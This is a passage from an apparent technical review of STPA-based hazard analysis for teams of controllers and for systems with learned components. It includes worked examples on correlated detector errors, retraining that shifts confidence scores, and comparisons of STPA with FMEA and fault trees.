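| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate directly with each other | Two aircraft both choose to climb |
| Mutually closing control loops | Controllers help complete each other's loops | One gives a command and the other does not report the result |
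| Cognitive alignment | Controllers have compatible models of the situation | One assumes the car will stay still while the other prepares to move it |
| Shared authority | Several controllers may give the same command | Each leaves the command to the other |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands control to another | The receiver is not ready |
| Dynamic authority | The commands a controller may give change over time | A controller continues giving commands after losing the authority to do so |
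| Dynamic hierarchy | The supervisor changes | Two controllers both act as supervisor |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave the team | The others rely on a controller that has left |
| Dynamic connectivity | The links between controllers change | A controller loses its link and misses a handover |

China Airlines flight 006 illustrates a dangerous transfer of authority. As Thomas describes it, the autopilot was compensating for a malfunctioning engine and reached the limit of what it could do, but the pilots had no indication of this. When the aircraft began to turn slightly, they disengaged the autopilot to fly manually, and the aircraft immediately went into a dive. This was not an emergent failure in the strict sense, because an engine malfunction started the sequence. But disengaging an autopilot is a normal action, and it was dangerous here because the autopilot had been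 compensating for the engine.

Kopeikin and colleagues used the framework to classify 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, from collision avoidance and formation flight to planned drone swarms. Planned systems had more complex interactions than systems already in use. Kopeikin and colleagues caution that the sample does not represent all systems, but it suggests that analysts will increasingly have to account for changing roles as well as fixed ones.

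### Unsafe combinations

Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), uses this vocabulary to extend STPA. Analysts include the nine dynamics in the control structure, then look for unsafe combinations of commands instead of examining one controller's commands at a time.

Each combination states what every controller in the team does. Suppose controllers *c*₁ and *c*₂ can each give commands *u*₁ and *u*₂. Each controller can give or withhold each command, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. In one of them, *c*₁ gives neither command and *c*₂ gives only *u*₂. The analyst has to work out in which contexts this would be hazardous.

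The thesis groups the problems this search can reveal into gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. In the collision example, there is a gap if neither aircraft climbs and an overlap if both do. A transfer is dangerous during the handover, for example if one controller gives up control before the other takes over. A mismatch could arise if two controllers act on different assumptions about who is in charge.

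A separate table covers timing. For two controllers and two commands, it has eight entries, each stating that one controller starts or stops a command before the other controller starts or stops the other command. The car's rollback fits this form: "Auto Hold stops holding the brakes before Engine Idle Stop stops keeping the engine off, when the car is on a slope." An analyst working through the table would reach this entry without thinking of the rollback first.

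But the tables grow even faster than the earlier counts of pairs and triples. If *n* controllers can each give any of *k* commands, there are 2ⁿᵏ combinations of commands given and withheld. With three commands each, three controllers have 512 combinations and ten have 1,073,741,824.

Kopeikin handles this growth with an algorithm that automates part of the search and uses abstraction, which means grouping combinations that are similar for the purpose of the analysis. In a simplified version, the analyst could record for each command only whether no controller gives it, exactly one does, or several do. With three commands, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groups, however many controllers the team has. The analyst would then work out which controllers are involved only for the groups that could be hazardous.

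If the analyst recorded only whether anybody gives each command, there would be eight groups instead of 27, but one aircraft climbing would look the same as both climbing. Even the 27 groups could hide a problem if a command is safe from one controller and dangerous from another, so analysts need to check that the controllers they group together are interchangeable.

After finding an unsafe combination, the analysts look for its causes in four stages. They first consider how each controller could come to act as it does, then look for causes inside the controllers, then in the nine dynamics, and finally in the rest of the control loops. The last stage is largely the same as in ordinary STPA, which limits the extra work but means the method adds little to the analysis of problems in the feedback from the controlled process.

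Kopeikin and colleagues give an example of a cause that involves both controllers, from an earlier analysis of one person supervising several uncrewed aircraft. The fleet's automated controller proposes a plan, which the operator has to approve. If the controller updates the plan too often, the operator keeps having to restart the review, and the plan may no longer suit the mission by the time the operator approves it. The controller is keeping its plan up to date and the operator is being careful, so an analysis of either alone might find nothing wrong.

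### Crewed and uncrewed aircraft

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating together, a system that had already been through a hazard analysis. The thesis reports that the method found causal factors the earlier analysis had missed. Since the method's additional prompts concern the nine dynamics, the new factors presumably involve how the aircraft and their crews share, transfer or coordinate control.

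This is better evidence than a demonstration on a system not analysed before, because the earlier results provide a baseline. But the method's developer made the comparison, and a second analysis with more prompts would probably find something new in most systems. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to give separate teams the same system and the same amount of time, with only one team using the extension. They would also need to check which of the new causes could lead to a hazard in practice.

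Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024) applied STPA-Teaming to an early design in which aircraft exchange data by laser. The aircraft must keep their lasers pointed at each other as they move, so a manoeuvre that suits one can break the link for both. Bishop found scenarios involving flawed coordination as well as component breakdowns, and used them to recommend requirements. This shows that another analyst can follow the method before a detailed design exists, but Leveson supervised both this thesis and Kopeikin's, so the trial is not entirely independent.

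### What each method needs and could miss

The three extensions start from different information, which affects when an integrator can use them and what they are likely to overlook.

| Method | What the analysts need | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Placke and colleagues | Unsafe control actions for each component, including contexts | Conflicts in a context that nobody listed |
| Johnson | A model of which controllers depend on each other's decisions | Conflicts between components that seemed independent |
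| Kopeikin | A list of controllers, the commands each may give, and how their relationships can change | Conflicts with commands outside the chosen team, or differences hidden by grouping |

Placke's method probably suits an integrator whose suppliers have done their own STPA, because it reuses their results. The suppliers would have to share those results and, as with shared variables, use the same names for the same conditions.

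Johnson's questions are most useful where people and machines have to agree on roles, as in the drone course. They could also help with software components, but "common understanding" then needs a more precise meaning, such as two components using the same definition of "stationary". Fleming and Leveson's comparison of shared variables is better suited to checking whether components share definitions.

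Of the three methods, Kopeikin's is the most systematic about combinations and the only one designed for controllers that join, leave or change roles. Much of the method would be unnecessary for a car with three fixed features, but it becomes more relevant if a manufacturer adds features after sale or a platform moves control from one component to another when something breaks.

All three methods depend on the analysts noticing that two components affect the same thing. On the hill, Auto Hold controls the brakes and Engine Idle Stop controls the engine, so a diagram of the car's equipment would show two separate processes. The analysts see the conflict only if they draw the car's movement as the process that both features control.

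## What changes when the components are learned models?

The components in the examples so far follow written rules, so a supplier could say exactly when a signal such as "flaps extended" turned true. The developers of a learned component instead measure its error rate on examples it was not trained on, and set a limit on that rate. They might accept a pedestrian detector that misses at most 1% of pedestrians.

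An error rate is an awkward specification for hazard analysis because the definitions of "fault" and "emergent failure" both depend on whether a component meets its specification. If the detector's specification allows it to miss one pedestrian in 100, it is unclear whether such a miss is a fault.

### Whether a permitted error is a fault

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares a learned component with software that computes income tax. A tax return is either right or wrong, so one wrong return for valid input reveals a bug. Developers use machine learning when nobody can write down the rule, so they often have no standard for judging whether a particular output is correct. They expect occasional errors and judge the model by how well it serves its purpose overall. For some hard problems, they would be happy with 30% correct answers.

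*From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a paper on requirements for machine learning, treats failure as inherent in systems that have to generalise from examples. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that the data effectively specify what a learned component should do, and that no data set can include every possible input. The specification is therefore always incomplete.

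There is a logical reason too. An error rate describes a large number of outputs, so no single output can violate it.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, takes the opposite view and counts every incorrect response as a failure. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, so it will get a particular image wrong every time. In that respect its errors resemble ordinary bugs. The element of chance is in which inputs occur. If *e*(*x*) is 1 when the model is wrong about input *x* and 0 when it is right, Pai's probability of failure is

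*P*(failure) = Σ *e*(*x*) × *P*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability of meeting input *x* and the sum covers all inputs.

The formula also shows how a component can stop meeting its specification without changing. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. If it encounters 10% of its pedestrians at night, it misses 0.95% overall and meets a 1% limit. If the manufacturer then sells the car to a delivery company and the detector encounters half of its pedestrians at night, it misses 2.75%. An error rate therefore means little unless the specification also states the conditions in which it applies.

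Pai uses the probability to work out how accurate a model has to be in a system that warns an aircraft's crew when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows missed signs to prevent the warning on 4 flights in 10,000. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 for each sign because an average flight is expected to pass two. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the component confirms a sign only if the model detects it in enough of them. The model can therefore fail on one image without the component failing.

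Suppose, using invented numbers, that the component needs six detections in 12 images to register a sign, and the model misses the sign in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the component overlooks about one sign in 20,000. But the 12 images show the same sign from nearly the same angle. If one sign in ten is dirty, and the model misses those signs in every image and detects all the others, the component overlooks one sign in ten, even though the error rate per image is still 10%.

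The choice between the two answers affects which accidents count as emergent:

| Event | If errors within the permitted rate are not faults | If every error is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The only detector misses a pedestrian, within its permitted rate | No fault, but no interaction either | Fault |
| Two detectors, both within their rates, miss the same pedestrian | Emergent failure | Common-cause failure |
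| The detector identifies a pedestrian, but another component misinterprets the result | Emergent failure | Emergent failure |
| The detector misses more pedestrians than its specification allows | Fault | Fault |

Treating every error as a fault means that accidents involving a wrong output can't be emergent, and analysts may then concentrate on the model's accuracy. If permitted errors don't count as faults, analysts could call every ordinary perception mistake emergent, but requiring the hazard to arise from interaction prevents this. For example, if a car hits somebody only because its one detector made a permitted error and missed them, the accident involves neither a fault nor an emergent failure.

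The narrower definition of a fault fits the first answer better, since a supplier can meet a 1% limit and still deliver a detector that misses people. Analysts can avoid much of the dispute by asking whether the hazard would still occur if the model's output were correct. If it would, as in the third row, the hazard is emergent under either answer.

Making a model more accurate does not remove that kind of hazard. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) treat benchmark results as a property of a component. They consider these results necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish that a system is safe.

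### Retraining under an unchanged interface

Many detectors attach a confidence score to each object they report, usually a number between 0 and 1. Other components use the score to decide how to act. An interface control document can specify the score's range, format and update rate, but training determines how the score relates to whether the detection is correct.

Two detectors can rank objects in the same order and still give them different scores. Suppose 95 of every 100 objects that one detector scores at 0.7 are pedestrians, but only 70 of every 100 are for another. A component that brakes at 0.7 will behave differently with each detector, even though both send scores in the same format. Retraining a detector can create the same difference between its old and new versions.

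The flap supplier changed the meaning of "flaps extended" by deliberately rewriting a rule. When developers retrain a model to improve its accuracy, its scores may shift as an unnoticed side effect.

Retraining is also likely to be frequent. The National Academies consider it necessary for any system that will encounter new kinds of objects, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the developers collected their data. They describe a continuous loop in which engineers collect examples of the new object, retrain the perception system and modify the control system to match. On a shared platform, different companies may be responsible for the two systems.

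One practitioner interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) says that a slight problem in a learned component can completely degrade the whole system. This is one person's experience, but it is a reason not to assume that a small change to a model will have a small effect.

### Models that err together

Engineers often add a second detector to catch what the first one misses. Another interviewee in the automotive perception study describes running several algorithms with different sensors in parallel, partly so that each has a reasonable requirement to meet.

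If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, they both miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If they always miss the same people, the probability is 1 in 100. For the cases in between, let *p* be the miss rate of each detector and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The probability that both miss is

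*P*(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation between misses | Pedestrians that both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 920 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a joint miss about 11 times as likely. The calculation resembles the one for false signals from two Boeing 747 engines, but the shared cause may now be in the training data. If labellers tended to leave out pedestrians behind parked cars, two companies that bought the labelled images could produce detectors with the same blind spot, and partitioning the detectors on the platform would not remove it.

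Much of the evidence on correlated errors comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two models from Meta, one apparently built on the other, agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on over 99%, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models. Models tended to agree more if they shared a developer or architecture, or if they were more accurate.

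*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar errors, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Hard questions do not seem to explain the trend, because errors were only slightly more alike on them. Using different model architectures may not prevent it. If the trend also applies to perception, two suppliers who each improve their detector could reduce its miss rate but make the remaining misses less independent.

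Similar patterns appear in forecasting and law. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three language models made 568 forecasts, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This correlation is based on the size and direction of forecasting errors, so engineers can't use it in the formula for missed pedestrians.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, or about 1 in 60. If each had been wrong half the time, independently of the rest, they would all have been wrong on only 1 in 32,768.

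A car could brake whenever any detector reports a pedestrian, instead of taking a majority vote. This would cause more false alarms, but the car would miss a pedestrian only when all the detectors do. Correlation between the detectors' errors makes these joint misses more common.

Results on legal questions may not apply to camera images, but *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds related errors in models trained on tables, images and text. In one experiment, the researchers trained eight models on the same housing data, leaving a different input variable out of each, and the errors were still related. Small differences in input are therefore a weak basis for assuming independence. Differences between sensors may still keep errors apart, since a radar does not depend on light as a camera does.

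An integrator can measure the problem by running both detectors on the same scenes and counting the pedestrians that both miss. Of 10,000 pedestrians, two independent detectors that each miss 1% would both miss about one, while two identical detectors would both miss about 100. The suppliers' separate test results would not give this number, because each company normally reports only its own misses.

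### Outputs that become inputs and training data

When one model's output feeds another, the second may depend on the first one's mistakes. Kästner and colleagues illustrate this with a photo-captioning system from *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), a study of systems built from several learned components. One model lists the objects in a photograph, another writes 500 possible sentences about them, and a third chooses the best sentence.

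For a photograph of a teddy bear on a keyboard, the object model's list included a computer that was not there, and the caption placed the bear on a computer. When the researchers replaced the list with a correct one, the new caption described a person wearing glasses, although the photograph contained no person. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the corrected list put more emphasis on the glasses, and that the language model assigned a higher probability to a person wearing them than to a toy wearing them.

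In conventional software, they argue, correcting one component can expose a bug that already existed elsewhere. But a learned component may have adapted to common mistakes in its input, so correcting those mistakes upstream can make its output worse. *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the chatbot software Rasa, recommends training and evaluating the whole system as well as its components, and says that even Rasa's developers would have trouble identifying all the interactions.

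Learned models add a new form of data coupling. A model that receives a signal can depend on the pattern of errors in the signal as well as on its meaning, and the model's developers may not know this. Fleming and Leveson's comparison of shared variables relies on suppliers to state such dependences, but suppliers can't state one that appeared during training unless somebody tests for it.

Developers can also train new models on data from an earlier model's operation, as Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, so a model's outputs can influence the data for its successor. Suppose a carmaker saves images for training whenever the automatic brakes operate. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car doesn't brake, the image isn't saved, and the next version may make the same mistake. If a second company uses the first detector to label its own training images,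 its detector could have the same blind spot, even though it was meant to be an independent check.

These loops run over months and pass through several companies, while a diagram of the car in operation covers fractions of a second. Analysts will miss these loops unless the control structure includes the people and software that select the training data.

### A better detector that makes a car less safe

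The following example is constructed, and its values are invented. Three companies supply software for a car's shared platform:

- The **pedestrian detector**, a learned component, reports each pedestrian's position with a confidence score between 0 and 1.
- The **braking component** brakes when the score for a pedestrian in the car's path passes 0.7.
- The **speed planner** chooses a lower speed when the scores suggest that pedestrians are near the road.

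The detector supplier retrains its model on more images. The new version misses fewer pedestrians and gives fewer false alarms, but it gives distant objects lower scores. A pedestrian's score now passes 0.7 when the car is 18 m away instead of 30 m, but the interface control document stays the same.

The braking component takes *t* = 0.5 seconds to apply the brakes, which then slow the car at *a* = 7 m/s². At speed *v*, the car needs a stopping distance of

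*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, this is 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 m. The old detector left 9.3 m to spare. With the new one, the car travels 6.9 m before the brakes act and has only 11.1 m left in which to slow. It reaches the pedestrian at

√(*v*² − 2*a* × 11.1) ≈ 6.2 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

The speed planner makes this worse because it treats lower scores as a sign of a clearer road. It now sets a speed of 60 km/h on a street where it used to set 50, so the car needs 28.2 m to stop.

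| Speed | Score passes 0.7 at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 30 m | Stops 9.3 m before the pedestrian |
| 60 km/h | 30 m | Stops 1.8 m before the pedestrian |
| 50 km/h | 18 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 18 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 43 km/h |

The higher speed would not have caused a collision by itself, but with late braking it almost doubles the impact speed and gives the car about 3.7 times as much energy when it hits.

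All three components meet their specifications. The detector is more accurate than before, the braking component responds to a score of 0.7 within half a second, and the planner slows down for high scores. The detector reports the pedestrian correctly, with a score that reflects real uncertainty at a distance. The collision is therefore an emergent failure even if model errors count as faults.

A more precise interface document might not have helped. Even if it had defined the score as the probability that the object is a pedestrian, the new version could have fit that definition better than the old one, whose scores tended to be too high. The braking component had in effect relied on those inflated scores.

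### Which step of the analysis exposes the problem

In ordinary STPA, the danger first appears in the third step, among the unsafe control actions. For example, the braking component provides the Brake command too late when a pedestrian is in the car's path, or the speed planner commands 60 km/h when a pedestrian is near the road. In the fourth step, an analyst looking for causes of late braking may suggest that a real pedestrian's score stays below 0.7 for too long.

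This would be a good result, but it depends on when the engineers do the analysis. If they analysed the car before the retraining, they would have checked the scenario against the old detector, seen that its score passed 0.7 at 30 m, and concluded that the car could stop. The four steps don't include repeating the check after the detector improves. The teams for the two receiving components might also assess their scenarios separately, one assuming a speed of 50 km/h and the other assuming that braking starts at 30 m.

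Fleming and Leveson's procedure for shared data addresses both gaps. In the independence analysis, the integrator lists "pedestrian ahead" as a variable that both receivers use, then compares how each one uses the score. The lower boundary of 0.3 is also invented.

| Score | Braking component | Speed planner | What may be on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | Brakes | Slows down | A pedestrian |
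| 0.3 to 0.7 | Waits | Allows a higher speed | A pedestrian too far away to identify with confidence |
| Below 0.3 | Waits | Allows the highest speed | Nothing, or a pedestrian the detector has missed |

The components conflict in the middle row. While the braking component waits for more certainty, the planner speeds up, which increases the distance the braking component will need. Neither receiver has an "unknown" value. In the coupling safety assessment, engineers could add one and require the planner to slow down for a possible pedestrian. The National Academies recommend similar behaviour for a car that can't identify an object 100 m ahead.

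Another option is to let several components propose a speed and always choose the lowest, which Kästner and colleagues mention as a way to resolve conflicts in self-driving cars. This works when at least one component recognises the danger. Here the same low score misleads the planner and delays the braking, so there may be no lower speed to choose.

The change impact analysis would catch the retraining, provided the analysts had recorded an assumption such as "the score passes 0.7 at least 30 m from an adult pedestrian in daylight". With conventional software, the supplier can compare this assumption with the changed rule, but retraining produces no such rule to inspect, so someone has to measure whether the assumption still holds. Each assumption about a learned component therefore needs a test that the supplier or integrator repeats after every update.

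The assumption should also specify how often it has to hold. An average distance of 30 m could include many pedestrians whose scores pass 0.7 only at 18 m. A usable requirement might set a minimum distance for 99.9% of pedestrians in stated light and weather, and other safeguards would have to cover the rest.

A test of the complete car might find the problem without this analysis. But a braking test at a fixed 50 km/h would reveal the late braking but not the higher speed. Engineers who have compared the uses would know to let the planner choose the speed during the test.

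### Adding development and retraining to the analysis

Several research groups have adapted hazard analysis to machine learning, often by including the model's development as well as its operation. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components, and their summary table lists only two that model the development process. The rest cover the system after deployment, when the cause of an error may already be hidden in the training data.

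DeepSTPA adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, as well as loops inside the model, down to its individual layers. In a case study of a learned controller that operates a car's emergency brakes, the extra loops revealed causes such as an incomplete reward function, which is the formula that scores the controller's results during training.

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA identifies hazards "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA only "partially", but they made both judgements themselves. Some of the unsafe control actions they list are design settings, such as a layer examining too large a patch of the image at a time. This may reduce accuracy, but it is not a command, and the entry does not describe a situation in which it leads to a hazard. For a shared platform, control loops for development seem more useful than control loops for layers, because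 suppliers could include each retraining without disclosing the inside of the model.

An earlier method, HILLS, adapts HAZOP in a similar way (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*). It examines the system, the model's development and the model's interior as separate levels. New guidewords include "perturbed", for data an attacker has altered, and "incapable", for data that people can't label. A team could use the guideword "invalid", which covers values that may conflict with other components, to ask about mismatched scores.

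They applied HILLS to an underwater vehicle that finds and enters a dock. At the system level, they found that missing camera data could cause an erratic path, and at the development level, that mislabelled images could reduce accuracy. HILLS connects the two levels through matching guidewords, which they admit is subjective because two experts may describe the same cause differently.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, keep all four steps of STPA in their guideline, PHASE, but change how analysts apply them:

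- **Losses and hazards:** Losses include harms such as loss of privacy, and the analysis covers the model's development and use.
- **Control structure:** A component can change role. A medical alert advises a doctor, but in effect it controls the doctor if the hospital requires staff to follow it.
- **Unsafe control actions:** The four types stay the same, though social context often determines whether an action is unsafe.
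- **Loss scenarios:** Analysts consider updates, retraining and wider use that go beyond what the existing safeguards can handle.

The last change is the most relevant to the pedestrian detector. Rismani and colleagues say that traditional STPA usually doesn't consider such changes, because the systems it covers have fixed capabilities. That is broadly true of STPA's four steps, but analysts who expect hazards from retraining could use Fleming and Leveson's record of assumptions to decide which scenarios to reopen.

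The guideline's case studies covered software that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learned controller for insulin doses, and platforms that generate images from text. In the sepsis case, an audit of the model alone could find its performance acceptable, even though a doctor might trust or misread an imperfect alert and make the wrong diagnosis. This problem arises between a model and a person rather than between two models. One researcher carried out the analyses and checked the hazards with experts and against published work. No comparison team used ordinary STPA, so the study doesn't show how many of the hazards the changes helped to find.

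### Testing behaviour that nobody can read

Analysts can look for inadequate rules in conventional software by reading its requirements. A neural network has no readable rules, so in *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) look for loss scenarios by experiment. Their method is for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Analysts divide a mission into phases, disturb the model in each one, and use the hazards they find to revise its training.

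They trained a simulated drone to fly through a forest and land, then tested how it avoided a tree in different winds.

| Wind speed | Flights that avoided the tree |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drop at 9 m/s is large enough to be convincing even with only 20 flights. But the difference between 55% and 40% may be due to chance, because with so few flights the true rate behind the 55% could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%.

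Without wind, the drone avoided the tree every time but sometimes came closer than the minimum separation of 0.25 m. The analysis had defined that as a hazard, so the 100% success rate included hazardous flights. The evidence therefore does not support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone is safe in conditions close to its original training and in winds up to 4.5 m/s. They then added wind and a proximity penalty to the training, but do not report whether this helped.

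Experiments of this kind could test the recorded assumptions about the pedestrian detector. Engineers could vary light, distance and clothing and measure the distance at which the score passes 0.7. They would still need the comparison of uses to know that this distance matters.

### Interactions in a warehouse robot

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) comes closer to the problem of interacting components. The presentation describes an Amazon Robotics analysis of a robot that carries goods among warehouse workers. A learned perception system combines laser and camera data, and other software plans the path and controls the motors. Negri lists nine unsafe control actions and nine selected causes. Most of the causes involve a wrong process model rather than broken hardware.

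A robot is supposed to issue a Stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person in at least 95% of cases. In one scenario, with 15 people and eight robots in the same area, each component meets its own timing specification, but together they take 116 milliseconds to respond. This is an emergent failure in the strict sense if the delay leads to a hazard. The direct effect is small, since a robot at its top speed of 2 m/s travels only about 3 cm in the extra 16 milliseconds. In another scenario, a warehouse designed for 20 robots runs 50, and the delay reaches 180 milliseconds, in which a robot at top speed travels 36 cm in total.

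In a different kind of case, the lighting changes while the model stays the same. Over three months, the light becomes bluer and the perception system's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7%, so it makes more than four times as many errors. The system now has a fault if its specification requires 98% accuracy in the warehouse, but it still passes if the specification requires 98% on a fixed set of test images, although the danger to workers is the same.

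Negri found these scenarios with the ordinary steps of STPA, which is encouraging for the method's use with learned components. But the presentation describes work in progress, and trials with 10 and then 120 robots are still to come. Negri does not say in the presentation whether the delays and the loss of accuracy were measured or assumed for the analysis.

### One learned component at a time

The adaptations cover several kinds of learned component, but their case studies rarely look at how one affects another.

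| Study | System | Learned part that the analysts examined |
|---|---|---|
| HILLS | Underwater vehicle | Perception only, although the project also used a learned motion planner |
| DeepSTPA | Car with emergency braking | One braking controller |
| PHASE | Sepsis alert, insulin dosing and image generation | One AI system in each case |
| RL-STPA | Simulated drone | One model that controls the whole flight |
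| Negri | Warehouse robot | One perception system |

The image platforms in the PHASE study are a partial exception. They combine an image-generating model with classifiers that filter the prompts and results. After an update, the model could produce images that an unchanged filter misclassifies. But the parts belong to one product, so these platforms are not a test of what happens when separate companies supply them.

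*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes a related case for studying the most advanced AI models together with their filters, monitoring and incident procedures. The paper says it is "conceivable" that some interactions could produce behaviour that an analysis of each process alone would miss. This possibility is a reason to look for such behaviour, but it isn't evidence that STPA has found it.

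Two searches of a large preprint archive found no hazard analysis of several separately developed AI components on one platform. Companies may have done such work without publishing it, and incident collections could contain relevant cases. The closest match was the essay by Kästner and colleagues, which treats combining models as a problem of unexpected interactions but does not carry out a hazard analysis. They point to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, which combines 18 learned models. An analyst would have 153 pairs of models to consider before including the conventional software.

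## Do these methods find failures that occur without a fault?

The evidence on whether STPA detects emergent failures comes mostly from conventional systems such as train doors, car brakes and aircraft engines. Supporters of the method make three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- STPA can express emergent failures. One worked example is enough to show this.
- STPA finds more of them than other methods do. This needs a fair comparison.
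- STPA finds most of them. This needs some idea of how many there are.

### What would count as detection

An analysis has detected a failure if it meets three conditions:

- The analysts wrote the scenario down before the event.
- A test or real operation confirmed it.
- Analysts using another method had the same information and missed it.

Writing the scenario down first guards against hindsight. Anyone who has read about the Boeing 747 at Johannesburg can draw a control structure in which the flaps retract during take-off, so a description written afterwards is weak evidence that a method can find such failures. The scenario also needs confirmation, because a long list may include some that could never happen. The comparison is needed because a second team often finds something new in a design, whichever method it uses.

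For an emergent failure, the scenario must also involve no fault, and few studies count such scenarios separately.

When a hazard analysis correctly warns of an accident, the warning is hard to confirm, because engineers who believe it change the design and the accident never happens. They could test the unchanged design, but operation will confirm the warning only if somebody ignored it or never received it.

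### Expressing emergent failures

The flaps signal and Autobrake examples show that STPA can express a hazard that occurs without a fault. An industrial project suggests that some older methods can't express such hazards. Engineers at Bell, a helicopter manufacturer, used STPA alongside standard methods on a future aircraft with advanced autonomy. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the team had planned to add STPA's findings to the standard analyses, but some of the unsafe behaviours the team found did not fit into a functional hazard assessment, because the standard methods model only certain kinds of cause.

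An analyst can include a cause that is not a fault in an FMEA, although the method does not lead them to it. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) analyses a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not react. One row of its FMEA lists an "erroneous specification" as a possible cause of the system miscalculating an object's speed. Software that correctly follows a wrong specification has no fault in the narrow sense.

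### Comparisons without a known answer

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*, compared three methods using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time:

| System | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
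|---|---|---|---|
| Train door control | Group A | Group B | Group C |
| Anti-lock brakes | Group C | Group A | Group B |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Group B | Group C | Group A |

This rotation reduces the chance that one strong group or one easy system will make one method look better. The students did not know the hypotheses. They had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to derive safety requirements for the software. Five had some background in safety analysis, but in fault trees or FMEA rather than STPA.

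| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The STPA groups reported 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups, but they also took longer. Per minute, their lead was only about 10%.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three and called the result "recall", which normally means the share of existing items that a method finds. The three shares add up to exactly 100%. They would add up to more if two methods had produced the same requirement and the total included it only once. So either no two groups produced the same requirement, which seems unlikely for a train door, or the total includes duplicates and the figure measures how many requirements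 each group wrote.

The share of types is more informative, but the researchers defined the types partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may favour STPA. Each group submitted one joint report per task, so each method's results come from only three reports. The groups had no known flaw to find, and the averages do not separate requirements about faults from requirements about interactions.

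Sulaman and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion, that FMEA and STPA "deliver similar analysis results". One of them had carried out the STPA for an earlier study, and another did the FMEA from the same documents without reviewing the earlier results. They estimated that both analyses had taken about the same time.

The result deserves attention because, as Sulaman and colleagues point out, earlier comparisons came from people who had helped develop STPA. However, each method had only one analyst, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the analyst's skill. The FMEA analyst had experience with safety-critical systems and used a version of the method adapted to software. A less experienced analyst, or one using an ordinary hardware FMEA, might have found less.

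Comparisons by STPA's developers are more favourable to it. In one that Sulaman and colleagues describe, STPA identified every cause in the existing fault trees for a Japanese cargo spacecraft, plus others involving software and system integration. In another, it produced 19 safety requirements missing from two official analyses of a procedure for changing altitude over oceans. Both comparisons show that other methods missed something, but not that the additional causes would have led to an accident.

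### Comparisons with real events

Thomas and Van Houdt summarise a stronger case, which began at Rolls-Royce. In 2014, an analyst applied STPA to an aircraft engine control system that had already passed its safety assessment, independent reviews and two years of flight tests. The analyst found a potentially catastrophic scenario involving the engine, its controls, the sensors and the environment. The analyst also identified 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several late design changes.

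Other aircraft received control systems with the same purpose, which their developers had analysed only with standard methods. One of these systems unexpectedly shut down both engines during operation, and a second such event followed later. Thomas and Van Houdt say that unsafe commands or design in the automation, missing requirements and unanticipated pilot actions contributed to both events. They say both happened "in exactly the way" STPA had predicted. The changes made to the software and procedures after the second event matched the solutions from the earlier analysis.

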